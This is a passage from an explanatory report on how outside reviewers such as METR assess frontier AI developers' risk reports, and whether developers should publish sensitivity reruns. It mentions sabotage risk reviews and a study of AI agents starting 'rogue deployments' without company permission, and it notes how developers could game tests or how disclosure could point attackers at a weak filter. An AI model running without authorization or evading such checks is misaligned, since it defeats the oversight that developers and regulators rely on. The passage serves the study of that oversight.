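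METR reviewed two versions of the sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6, dated 11 February and 3 March 2026. It asked more than two dozen questions about specific parts of the report, and Anthropic answered them. METR also read a draft of Anthropic's internal review and five passages that Anthropic removed from the public version (METR, *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, 2026).

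METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), which covers the February version, found the evidence generally clear, "with some places where additional analysis could improve the report". METR's review of the March version contains the same sentence. Anthropic's changes had therefore not supplied all the analysis METR thought would help, and METR, unlike EPA, could not require it.

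METR next reviewed the section of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report on catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models, up to Claude Opus 4.6, automating research and development. Again there were two reviews. When METR (2026) published them in May, it expected Anthropic to make matching changes to the public report, though perhaps in different words. It promised another review if the final text differed in a way that affected its opinions. Readers need that promise because a reviewer's approval covers only the version it read.

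| Anthropic's document | What METR used beyond the public text | What followed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pilot sabotage report, 2025 | Unredacted drafts, further written and spoken evidence | Several revisions of the report and the review |
| Sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6, 2026 | Five redacted passages, a draft internal review, answers to over two dozen questions | A new version and a second review |
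| Automated research section, February 2026 | Material that included evidence from the previous review | An updated review and expected changes to the public report |

In its sabotage reviews, METR summarizes the redactions and tries to mark conclusions that draw on unpublished evidence. Readers can then tell which parts of the argument anyone can check and which depend on trusting METR.

Anthropic can also publish a risk report without an outside review. Its August 2026 report covers events up to 15 July and describes capabilities, behaviour, safeguards and the level of risk for each kind of threat. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi (2026) writes that the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose Anthropic's board, could have requested an external review but had not. He thinks the Trust should request one next time at the latest. He also thinks a month between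 the cut-off date and publication is now a long time because so much can change.

### OpenAI, Google and Meta

OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework in May to explain how its practices fit the California law and the European code. Its older Preparedness Framework remains the basis of its approach and includes practices that go beyond the law. A framework describes how a company assesses models in general, so a reader needs the assessment of a particular model to find the assumptions made about it and see whether anyone varied them.

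OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* uses the word "systemic" to cover two different legal definitions, systemic risk in Europe and catastrophic risk in California. The European code covers the manipulation of large populations, which California's list leaves out, and only California sets figures for deaths and damage. When OpenAI reports that a systemic risk stays acceptable under different assumptions, a reviewer needs to know which definition it used.

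METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a wider exercise, in which Google and Meta joined Anthropic and OpenAI. METR studied the risk that AI agents inside these companies might start a "rogue deployment", in which agents run without the company's permission, by examining whether they had the means, motive and opportunity.

METR tested internal models, with access to their written reasoning, and reviewed unpublished evidence about how well the companies control their agents. It gave each company a private report. The companies could choose which unpublished evidence METR made public but had no editorial control over the public report, according to METR's account on backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*. METR added that, except where it said otherwise, the companies had withheld nothing else important to its conclusions.

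This arrangement let METR compare companies and test claims it would otherwise have had to take on trust. A company could still keep an embarrassing figure out of the public report, but it could not make METR change its conclusion.

Anthropic has also let an outside red-teamer work inside the company for three weeks, according to *Landmark new METR report* (Wiblin, 2026). Someone inside a company may notice a danger that no document covers. A reviewer who only receives documents can question the inputs in them but will find it much harder to discover a missing input.

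### Should developers publish their reruns?

Developers have legitimate reasons to keep some of their analysis private. California and Illinois let them remove information from published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. Developers who do this must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as they safely can, and keep the original for five years.

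Commercial secrecy is the easiest objection to meet. A developer that doesn't want competitors to know how many users it bans or how much computing its tests consumed can still publish a ratio. In the invented misuse example, the argument fails if novices make a third more attempts than the developer assumed. Publishing that ratio shows the public the size of the margin without revealing the number of attempts. But judging whether a third is a comfortable margin requires the number and the evidence behind it, so the regulator or an independent reviewer should have both.

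The danger of misuse is harder to address, and it applies more to sensitivity studies than to ordinary summaries because a good study identifies the weakest points in an argument. If a developer reveals that its conclusion fails when one filter stops working, attackers learn which filter to target. The developer could instead publish the combined effect of all its safeguards and give the regulator the results for each one. The European code allows developers to leave details out of the public summary when publishing them would make safeguards less effective.

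Publication can also spoil a test. If the tasks are public, a developer may train a model on them, deliberately or by accident, which makes the score a weaker measure of the model's ability. The European code mentions "canary strings", markers that testers put in their files so that developers can exclude those files from training data. But a developer can keep the tasks secret and still publish how a score changes with the harness or the computing budget.

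A developer can also game a test in a subtler way, by preparing for the rerun. If it knows that the regulator will test a model with exactly twice the usual computing budget, it can tune the model or its safeguards to pass at that budget. Agreeing on ranges before the analysis starts, as advised, can therefore give the developer a chance to cheat. To prevent this, the regulator and the developer's safety staff could agree on the ranges without telling the people who train the model. The regulator could also keep a few reruns in reserve, if it had the access to do them itself.

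Openness lets more people find mistakes, which is a better argument for it than the California Legislature's, that the public would trust companies more if it knew more about their models. When officials and experts reviewed the same Hungarian chemical plant, their opinions differed at least as much as separate analyses had. A single regulator or reviewer, however capable, brings only one set of opinions. METR's published code and data let anyone try a different curve without a developer's permission.

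Disclosing dangerous details only to a regulator or reviewer is a reasonable compromise, but it depends on that person being competent, independent and free to speak. The European code has useful protections for independent evaluators who study models after release. Developers may not retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules, and normally cannot delay publication of their findings by more than 30 business days. The public has no similar access to officials' reviews of Model Reports.

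Private review also leaves less for later critics to examine. Outsiders can see from EPA's public docket that nobody ran all the disputed changes together in the 2014 review of the New Mexico repository. In Illinois, any of the AI auditor's notes that reach the state are exempt from public-records requests. If the auditor does not request an important run, outsiders may have no way of noticing.
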